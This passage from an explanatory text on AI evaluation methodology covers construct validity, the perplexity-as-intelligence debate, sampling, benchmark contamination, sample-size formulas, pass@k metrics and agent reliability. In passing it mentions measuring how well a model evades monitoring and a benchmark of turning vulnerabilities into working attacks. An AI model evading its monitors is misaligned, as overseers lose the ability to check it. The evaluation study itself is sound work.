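Its creators defined the task clearly, as problems that need only basic arithmetic, and said it was useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". They attributed the difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have liked them to estimate how much each contributes, for example by marking how far each problem depends on one or the other. Scores also depend on arithmetic, so they aren't comparable if some testers give the model a calculator, as the creators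 did, and others don't. Bean and colleagues suggest asking for an expression such as 12 × 8 × ¼ and having the scoring program evaluate it.

The items were new, their writers worked from varied starting prompts, and people checked the items before release. The creators also ran their models several times and gave standard deviations. Bean and colleagues would add reworded versions of the questions, because models are sensitive to wording, which school exams don't test for. The creators did no error analysis and kept no secret set of items to check for contamination. Models later did significantly worse on a fresh set of similar questions.

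How much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from a score. The score is enough to claim that a model answered 95% of these problems correctly. To claim that it can solve grade-school word problems in general, a tester needs new problems, since the model's training data may include the old ones. The tester could start by changing numbers in the old problems, such as the baker's 12 trays to 13. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as generally valid for this second claim but warn about contamination.

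A claim about multi-step mathematical reasoning also needs evidence that the errors come from bad reasoning rather than misreading or arithmetic, and some success on harder mathematics. A claim about "reasoning" in general would also cover drawing conclusions from a contract or noticing that a question has no answer. GSM8K tests neither, and we can't assume that skill at its word problems carries over. The results of Desai and colleagues make this broader claim even harder to support, because even agreement with other "reasoning" benchmarks would not distinguish reasoning from general ability.

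### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

In late 2026 the two leading American AI companies disagreed publicly about a question of construct validity. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

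Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that it has not seen. For a text of n tokens, its logarithm, also called the loss, is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(probability that the model gave to each actual next token)

A lower loss means better prediction of the next token. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce important results in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

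Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In his view, surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, so measuring prediction should give warning of them even when nobody knows which abilities to test for. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Measuring perplexity also requires no grader, because the text itself supplies the correct answers, and using a private text avoids contamination.

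Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. First, loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers. Second, developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. Third, a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

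The figures support Kaplan on the first drawback. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, also lists GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index (137 against 149), so perplexity ranks the two in the wrong order. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal.

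Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of the gap for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a public capability index still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that carries over to closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. In Pachocki's favor, the result was much the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, so OpenAI's use of code alone may not be a serious weakness.

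The number is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, a gap nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that did the mathematics. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference. Companies would still be testing on their own code, so Kaplan compares only the slopes of the two curves. An outside evaluator could test every company's models on the same private text, if the companies let it test their unreleased models.

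Kaplan's side of the comparison has a weakness too. The public index that Ivanov used, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale, and if Anthropic's index is similar, it has the flaws of its benchmarks. When loss and the index disagree, they can't both be good measures of overall ability, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which is flawed. The case against loss is strong because the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 fits what people know about the models, which is that o1 had much more training in reasoning and was better at hard problems.

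So perplexity has good evidence behind it as a measure of pretraining. Raschka (2026) uses OpenAI's figures this way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* to argue that pretraining is still improving. Calling perplexity "model IQ" is a much larger claim, and the figures contradict it wherever models differ in their later training. Pachocki's mention of "other measurements" is consistent with this, and Kaplan also wants several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. They still disagree, mostly about how much weight perplexity should have in a limit. Even a perfect measure of today's models might stop working once companies had a reason to improve their models in ways that didn't change the measured number.

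### The cost of asking for evidence

People who need a test soon may reasonably object to all this. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips and also had to set up 56 benchmarks. Liu and colleagues concede that documenting every choice and running validity experiments could be expensive and slow, and that their procedure might discourage people from building benchmarks or become a box-ticking exercise. If OpenAI had kept its loss figures private until someone had validated them, Kaplan could not have compared them with Anthropic's index, a comparison that provides some of the best validity evidence so far.

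But the amount of evidence needed should depend on the claim, so a tester in a hurry can make a smaller claim. OpenAI needed very little evidence to publish its models' losses as a record of how well the models predict its code, but it would need far more to base an industry-wide limit on them. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, only that designers explain the ones they skip. Some of the evidence is also getting easier to gather, since Desai and colleagues have released their scores and the creator of a new benchmark could run it on a few of the same models.

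A smaller claim doesn't help if the decision depends on the larger one. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs more than evidence that it predicts code well. The contract firm is in an easier position because its test items are a random sample of the work it wants done. It has to make sure that the paralegal's dates are right and are the ones its staff need, but it doesn't have to show that the model "understands contracts".

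## Drawing the test items and deciding how many

The contract firm can draw a random sample because it has a complete list of its 12,000 contracts. Someone testing a general chatbot has no list of everything users might ask, and usually starts from whatever questions already exist. Both testers should decide what the items have to represent before choosing them.

### Specifying the population

The population is D, the distribution of prompts in the work that matters. "Our contracts" is too vague a description of it. The archive may include contracts that lapsed years ago and need no reminders. The firm will also use the model on contracts it hasn't signed yet, and the archive is only a stand-in for those. If staff type their own questions instead of using one fixed prompt, the firm needs to sample their questions as well as the contracts.

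Statisticians call the list from which a tester draws items the sampling frame. Contracts that a buyer keeps in a private folder aren't in the frame, so the test will never include them. If those contracts are messier than the rest, the score will be too high no matter how many items the firm tests.

Testers without such a list often use a log of past prompts. But a log records what people asked an older model, and people who got bad answers may have stopped asking that kind of question.

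### Random, stratified, targeted and convenience sampling

In simple random sampling, every item in the frame has the same chance of selection. The standard formulas for margins of error apply directly, and the tester's ideas about which items are interesting can't affect the result. But a random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 5% of the firm's contracts are framework agreements (long documents that set the terms for many later orders), a random draw of 200 contracts will include about ten, too few to show how well the model handles them.

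Stratified sampling solves this problem. The tester divides the frame into groups, draws at random within each group, and then weights the results by each group's share of the frame. The firm might get these results:

| Type of contract | Share of archive | Number drawn | Number correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own template | 75% | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Supplier's form | 20% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
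| Framework agreement | 5% | 60 | 33 | 55% |

The model got 157 of the 200 contracts right, or 78.5%, but this understates its accuracy on the archive because the firm deliberately drew a lot of difficult contracts. The weighted figure is

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.90

The estimate's margin of error is about 4 points, the same as for a simple random sample of 200. The firm has also learned that the model fails on nearly half of the framework agreements, and can give those to a paralegal.

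In targeted sampling, the tester picks items that are likely to reveal something, such as contracts with an amendment that changes the end date. This is a good way to find faults but a bad way to estimate how common they are. For example, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems in which a model has to fix a reported bug. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty, but the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose the problems most likely to have something wrong with them.

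Bean and colleagues distinguish targeted sampling from criterion sampling, in which the tester selects items by a fixed rule. If the firm tested only contracts longer than 50 pages, for instance, the score would apply only to contracts that long.

The calculator-free mathematics exam that Bean and colleagues use as an example of convenience sampling is the AIME, an American competition for school students. Suppose that a model solves 95% of problems with easy numbers but only 70% of problems with awkward ones, and that an accounting firm wants to use it for work in which 80% of the problems have awkward numbers. The exam would suggest an accuracy of 95%, while the accuracy on the firm's work would be

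0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.75

Using more exam problems wouldn't help. With 1,000 of them, the firm would get 95% with a margin of 1.4 points, but that figure would still be wrong for its own problems. A random sample of 100 of its own problems would have a wider margin, about 8 points, but would estimate the right number. Bean and colleagues likewise advise testers to use random or stratified samples, and note that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one.

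Convenience samples are still popular because they often come with an answer key. The problems in SWE-bench Verified are bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and each already had a programmer's fix and tests. Writing 500 such problems from scratch would have taken far more work. But the score may not generalize to other programming languages or to a company's private code, and anyone training a model can download the same bug reports and fixes.

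### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways it happens. The training text that developers collect from the web may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and lessons that discuss its problems. Developers may also train on sets of questions and answers that resemble the benchmark, and some add test items on purpose to get a higher score. Restricting access to a benchmark helps only partly. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks to other sites, and even restricted items can leak indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on another's output.

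A milder form of the problem can also occur when the training data contains no test items. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers keep the techniques that raise their scores on a popular benchmark, those techniques gradually become specialised to it.

#### Detecting it

Developers can search their training data for text that matches the test items. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's looked for matching strings of 50 characters. These searches catch copies but miss reworded items. Outsiders usually can't run them because they don't have the training data.

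Another way to check whether a model has been exposed to the items is to see whether it can recite them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) about every problem in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem, and another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. These recitations are strong evidence of exposure, but they don't show how much exposure raised any model's score, and a model that recites nothing may still have been exposed to the items.

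Statistical methods for detecting contamination mostly rely on a model tending to be more confident about text it has seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained small reasoning models on test questions and then tried ten detection methods. For one model, the contamination raised scores by an average of 8.8 points across six benchmarks. Some methods detected it well under favourable conditions, but in other conditions nearly all the methods did about as well as guessing. So a negative result from these methods is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the test questions.

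#### Reworded items

Training data can contain reworded versions of many test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. If a test asks for a program that flattens a nested list, for example, a semantic duplicate might be a differently written program that does the same thing. The researchers found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming competition site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

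Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect with MuSR, a benchmark of 250 reasoning problems such as murder mysteries. They generated four variants of each problem in one half of the benchmark and mixed these 500 variants into a training set of 10,000 examples. They then tested the models on the other half, whose problems had no variants in the training set. The models' accuracy on this half was higher than that of the same models trained on a clean set, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

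Keeping half of a benchmark secret doesn't fully protect it, because the score on the secret half may also rise if the published half leads people to produce similar training examples. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also testing models on a second benchmark from the same field. If only the score on the first benchmark rises, the model has probably learned that benchmark's style of problem. They also recommend replacing items continually.

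The effect may not always be this large. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each problem had a realistic number of variants, but together the variants made up 5% of the training examples, which is a lot for a single benchmark. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 came from the clean model getting worse during training. Training on reworded logic puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark didn't help. Training on variants of MBPP problems also raised scores on a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, so those models had learned something more general.

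#### Fresh and private items

The best protection against contamination is to use items written after the model's training data was collected. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI also built a version from vulnerabilities that had appeared in the previous three months. A lower score on new items suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, since the new items may be harder. The tester can check whether the two sets are equally difficult by running both on a model trained before either existed, if one is available.

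Private items stay useful longer than public ones. The International Network suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private. For benchmarks that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, unique markers that developers can search for to remove the files from training data. Canary strings work only if developers filter for them and nobody copies the items without the marker. A drawback of private items is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. If a program can generate the items, as with parity, the tester can publish the program and draw a new set for every test.

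Spiesberger and colleagues discuss an objection to their concern: developers now try to cover all common tasks in training, so a model may be useful even if it only does well on familiar kinds of problem. The contract firm can accept this. If a model is good at the firm's contracts because it was trained on thousands of similar ones, it will be good at next year's contracts too. The firm would be misled only if the model had been trained on the test contracts themselves along with their expiry dates, which is unlikely for a private archive.

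### The number of items for one score

With N independent items, the share of correct answers will probably be close to the true accuracy μ. Hoeffding's inequality, which Cybenko and colleagues use in TEL'M, puts a limit on the chance of a large error:

Pr(|share correct − μ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − 2e^(−2Nε²)

Here ε is the margin of error on either side. Let α be the acceptable chance of a larger error, so α = 0.05 for 95% confidence. The tester needs

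2e^(−2Nε²) ≤ α

Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives −2Nε² ≤ ln(α/2), and therefore

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69. A margin of 5 points (ε = 0.05) therefore requires 3.69 / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 items, and a margin of 10 points requires 185.

The caption of a graph in TEL'M gives 738 items for ε = 0.1. This is right only if 0.1 is the full width of the interval, from 5 points below the estimate to 5 points above it. In the inequality and in TEL'M's appendix, ε is half the width, so a reader who followed the caption would test four times as many items as necessary.

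The parity experiment uses the formula correctly. At 99.9% confidence, the margin was 5.7 points with 1,163 strings of each length and 1.8 points with ten times as many, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of N. Cybenko and colleagues chose 99.9% because they had 38 intervals, one for each length, and wanted all of them to hold at once. The chance of this is 0.999³⁸, or about 96%, compared with 14% if each interval had 95% confidence. The higher confidence roughly doubles the number of items needed for the same margin.

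Hoeffding's inequality holds for any accuracy and any number of items, and this makes it cautious. Most testers use the normal approximation instead, which treats the error as following a bell curve:

N ≈ 1.96² × μ(1 − μ) / ε²

The factor μ(1 − μ) is largest when the accuracy is 50%. A tester who has no idea what the accuracy will be should use that worst case. For 95% confidence, the two methods give these numbers of items:

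| Margin | Hoeffding | Normal, worst case | Normal, accuracy near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 185 | 97 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 738 | 385 | 139 |
| ±2 points | 4,612 | 2,401 | 865 |

The normal approximation is usually safe if the tester expects at least ten right answers and ten wrong ones. The firm's 200 contracts meet this condition, with 20 errors, but the 35 items in the top row don't, because a model with 90% accuracy would make only three or four errors on them. The approximation fails when a model makes no errors. If the model gets 30 out of 30 right, the estimated margin is zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. For the same result, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 75% to 100%, and an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 88% to 100%. Hoeffding's inequality works well for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the accuracy, but an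 exact calculation is better for a small test or a nearly perfect model.

All these methods require independent items. If the firm's 200 contracts came from only 20 suppliers, and each supplier used the same wording in all its contracts, the model would probably get all of a supplier's contracts right or all of them wrong. The firm would then learn little more than it could from 20 contracts.

### The number of items for comparing two models

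Detecting a small difference between two models takes more items than measuring one model. Researchers usually aim for a statistical power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

Let d be the true difference in accuracy and s² the variance of the measured difference per item. With N items, the measured difference has a standard error of s/√N. At 95% confidence, the tester reports a difference if the measured one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly at this threshold, the measured difference would fall below it half the time, and the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

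d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√N, and therefore N ≈ 7.85 × s² / d²

Suppose that the models have accuracies of 80% and 83%. If each model answers its own random set of items, the variances add up:

s² = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.301

N ≈ 7.85 × 0.301 / 0.03² ≈ 2,600 items for each model

In a paired comparison, both models answer the same items, and only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose these make up 15% of all items, with only the better model right on 9% of all items and only the worse model right on 6%.

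s² = 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.149

N ≈ 7.85 × 0.149 / 0.03² ≈ 1,300 items

The paired comparison takes half as many trials. It also takes only a quarter as many items, 1,300 instead of 5,200, which is usually the greater saving when experts have to write each item or its answer. How much a tester saves depends on how often the models differ:

| Items on which exactly one model is right | Items needed for a 3-point difference |
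|---|---|
| 5% | about 430 |
| 10% | about 860 |
| 15% | about 1,300 |
| 30% | about 2,600 |

If the two models' errors were unrelated, the models would differ on about 30% of the items, and pairing would save no trials. But models tend to fail on the same difficult items, so they tend to differ on fewer than that, and pairing then saves trials. A tester can estimate the percentage of items on which the models differ from a small pilot run. An estimate from 50 items may easily be wrong by several points, so it's sensible to plan for a somewhat higher percentage than the pilot gives.

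The size of the difference matters even more, because halving it quadruples the number of items needed. The tester should choose the smallest difference that would change the decision. Suppose the contract firm would switch to the vendor's new model if it were 5 points better, and expects the two models to differ on 10% of contracts. The firm then needs about 310 contracts. With the 200 it already has, its chance of detecting a 5-point improvement is about 62%.

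### A benchmark with 92 items

Expert judgements are expensive, so tests that rely on them are often small. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge research proposals in AI safety. Each of its 92 items is a pair of proposals, and the model predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. Random guessing would score about 50%. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77%.

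The normal approximation gives the margin for the best model:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.10

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may be barely better than guessing. The evidence is weaker still because this model was the best of 19. If all 19 were guessing independently, the chance that at least one would reach 60% would be around 40%. The real chance is probably lower, since models tend to make similar choices. The gap between the model's 60% and the human 77% is harder to explain by luck, even though the human figure also has a margin of about 9 points. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the wide intervals make it hard to compare models with each other.

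The true margin is probably wider than 10 points because the pairs aren't independent. They come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so errors on one proposal can lower a model's score by several points. Without the ten-pair limit that Baig and colleagues set, a single proposal would have been in 40 of 166 pairs. If the 92 pairs give about as much information as 50 independent ones, the margin is 14 points.

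Smaller subsets are even less certain. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, despite instructions not to. But with only 18 pairs, the margin of error is about 20 points.

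The score also applies only to clear-cut choices, though a research manager often has to make close ones. The study kept a pair only if a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. There was a good reason for this criterion sampling, because researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering, so there was hardly a right answer to predict.

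The small number of pairs is understandable, since rating the proposals took about 90 hours of expert time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final benchmark. Four researchers rated the proposals for 45 questions, and for every five questions each researcher spent 90 minutes working alone and an hour in discussion. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with 60% accuracy from guessing, a tester would need about 190 independent pairs. Distinguishing two models that are 5 points apart and differ on 30% of the pairs would take about 930.

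## Turning a property into a number

The sample-size calculations assumed that each item gets its own score and that the result is the average of those scores. Accuracy works this way, but many properties don't. For example, testing whether a model gives the same date when the prompt is reworded requires comparing at least two answers. Choosing a metric, the third step of TEL'M, therefore includes deciding how to combine several answers.

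### Simple and compound metrics

Cybenko and colleagues call a metric simple if the tester scores independent answers one at a time and averages the scores. Accuracy is simple, and so is the share of dates that are more than a week off. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for any simple metric with scores between 0 and 1.

A compound metric needs sets of related prompts, because the tester has to compare answers within each set. To measure sensitivity to wording, for example, the tester asks the same question in several ways. A compound metric may be calculated from averages, but the usual formulas don't directly give a margin of error for the final number.

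It is also easy to overestimate how much data there is. If the contract firm runs five wordings of its prompt on 200 contracts, it gets 1,000 answers but only 200 independent sets. (Both kinds of metric may also depend on a grader that makes mistakes, which adds a separate error.)

### The distance from a model to a property

Few models have a strict property such as "always correct", so it is more useful to ask how close a model comes. With F_P as the set of functions that have the property P, the distance from a model L to the property is

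distance = the minimum, over all h in F_P, of Pr[h(x) ≠ L(x)], for x drawn from D

A model's distance from a property is the smallest share of its answers that would have to change for the model to have the property. A model with 90% accuracy is at a distance of 0.10 from "always correct" and 0.05 from "correct at least 95% of the time". For accuracy, the distance only restates the score. It is more useful for compound properties, because it measures them all in the same unit, the share of answers that would have to change.

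The distance doesn't measure how hard the model would be to fix. The function h can be any function, and Cybenko and colleagues point out that the closest one may be outside the model's architecture. Two models at a distance of 0.10 may therefore need very different fixes, ranging from just adding a calculator to a completely different design.

Property testing, a method from theoretical computer science, uses this distance to make a yes-or-no decision. Cybenko and colleagues suggest it for cases where the usual statistical methods are hard to apply. The tester chooses a distance ε and looks for a procedure with two guarantees:

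- If the model has the property, the procedure accepts it with a probability of at least 2/3.
- If the model is at a distance of ε or more from the property, the procedure rejects it with a probability of at least 2/3.

The tester can raise both probabilities from 2/3 to at least 95% by repeating the procedure 23 times on fresh items and taking the majority result.

Suppose the firm wants to test "always correct" with ε = 0.05. It could draw 22 contracts at random and accept the model only if every date is right. A perfect model always passes. A model that gets 5% or more of the contracts wrong passes with probability at most 0.95²², or about 32%, so both guarantees hold. This takes far fewer contracts than the 738 that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a margin of 5 points, because the firm is no longer estimating the model's accuracy.

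However, the guarantees don't cover the models in between. A model that gets 2% of contracts wrong doesn't have the property and isn't ε-far from it. It would pass the firm's test 64% of the time, and neither a pass nor a fail would count as a mistake under the rules. Cybenko and colleagues warn that a large share of possible models may be in this gap. For "always correct", the gap contains nearly every good model, since hardly any are perfect. If a model passes, the firm can therefore report only that a model with at least 5% errors would probably have failed, not that this one is always correct.

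### Success in several attempts

Testers often run a model several times on each task, and the way they combine the runs changes what they measure. If each independent trial has a 70% chance of success, then over five trials

Pr(at least one success) = 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8%

Pr(five successes) = 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

Testers usually call the probability of at least one success in k trials pass@k, and the probability of k successes in k trials pass^k. Neither follows from the average success rate, because they also depend on how the successes are spread over the tasks:

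| | 70% chance on every task | Always succeeds on 70% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| pass@5 | 99.8% | 70% |
| pass^5 | 16.8% | 70% |

To estimate these probabilities for one task from n trials with c successes, testers count groups of k trials. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

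pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The tester then averages over the tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the formula for pass@k, and *WRIT* (2026) uses the one for pass^k, which it credits to Yao and others (2024). Suppose that a model succeeds in four of five trials. Of the ten possible sets of three trials, four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the success rate instead gives 0.8³, or about 0.51, and this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

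This error appears in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran each model 20 times on each of the 507 business tasks in its new benchmark and used the shortcut to calculate pass^20. For GPT-5.2, the shortcut gives 11.75%, but the model succeeded in all 20 trials on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

The differences between metrics are much larger than this error. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, the most of any model, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, with 58.31%, but second on pass^20, with 46.89%. If Astra had a 58.31% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.002%, so its successes must be concentrated on tasks that it almost always completes.

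Other recent tests of programming agents found similar gaps over only three trials. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were two to three times as high when at least one trial had to succeed as when all three did. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which had only 17 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^3, at 78.8%.

The right metric depends on how people will use the model. Pass@k makes sense if something can easily pick out the successful attempt, such as a program that checks proofs. A company whose customers all send the same request needs pass^k. Figures for different k aren't comparable, because pass^20 can't be higher than pass^5 for the same model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well a model could do on its first attempt after more training, although some people read a high pass@k as a sign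 of this.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in any of these averages. A new version of an agent might become reliable on ten tasks and unreliable on ten others while its pass^k stays the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs task by task.

### Reliability apart from accuracy

The two models in the table above have the same accuracy but fail in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues from such cases that testers should measure reliability separately from accuracy, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) made the same case to the US standards agency. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its users can find out which ones and do them some other way, but they can't do this if it fails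 on different tasks each time.

But random failures have the advantage that repetition exposes them. If the contract firm's model had a 70% chance of finding each date, then at least three of five runs would agree on the right date 84% of the time, and a paralegal could check the contracts on which the runs disagreed. A model that always misreads the same contracts would give the same wrong date five times, so no disagreement would alert the paralegal. Fixed failures are therefore preferable mainly when users already know where they are, or when the task can't be repeated, as with issuing a refund. Rabanser and colleagues' argument is stronger because they studied agents that take actions like this.

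They borrowed four parts of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it keeps its accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their requests.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
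- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm this does.

They turned these into twelve metrics and used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has questions that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Each agent ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and reworded the instructions. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

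Accuracy rose steadily from older to newer models, but overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of this score because an average would hide a rare disaster. The agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Their stated confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which tasks they had failed.

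#### How separate the metrics are

The scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* suggest that reliability and accuracy are less separate than the argument implies. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92. Some of this comes from the formulas. For predictability, the formula is

1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a score exactly equal to its accuracy.

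The formula for consistent outcomes has the opposite problem. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the task's score is (2p − 1)². With five runs, the score is 1 for five successes or none, 0.36 for four or one, and 0.04 for three or two. An agent that fails every time therefore gets a perfect score. The least accurate of the 15 agents, which got 16.7% right, had the fifth-highest score for consistent outcomes. The number of runs also affects the score. A task with a true 50% chance of success would score 0.2 on average with five runs, and closer to 0 with more.

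The difference in scales also makes it hard to say that reliability "lags". Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, so it had plenty of room to rise, while robustness was at least 0.84 for every agent and had little. Agents with similar accuracy provide better evidence for measuring reliability separately. Three of them got between 49.9% and 52.8% right, but their scores for consistent outcomes were 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. A buyer couldn't have identified the most erratic of the three from accuracy alone.

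Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy is consistent by definition, but reply that current agents are far from this on realistic tasks. They also agree that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time isn't much use. Two limits of the study matter for buyers. It used only one set of supporting software per benchmark, and with 26 tasks, a τ-bench score of 70% has a margin of error of about 18 points when used to estimate performance on similar tasks.

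#### An error in the consistency formula

The first version of the study used a different, faulty formula for consistent outcomes. It divided the variance of the five results by p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of successes, and subtracted the ratio from 1. When every result is 0 or 1, the variance with the small-sample correction is 5/4 × p(1 − p), so the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results. The program replaced the resulting score of −0.25 with 0, so a task with four successes in five counted as no more consistent than one with three.

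Four readers noticed the problem. The final version divides by 0.25, the largest variance any success rate can produce, which gives (2p − 1)². Princeton University attributes the mistake to the correction factor. But removing that factor alone would have made the ratio 1 and left all those scores at 0, so the new denominator was the important change. Trying the formula by hand on a few simple cases, such as four successes in five, would have revealed the mistake before any agent ran.

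### Sensitivity to wording

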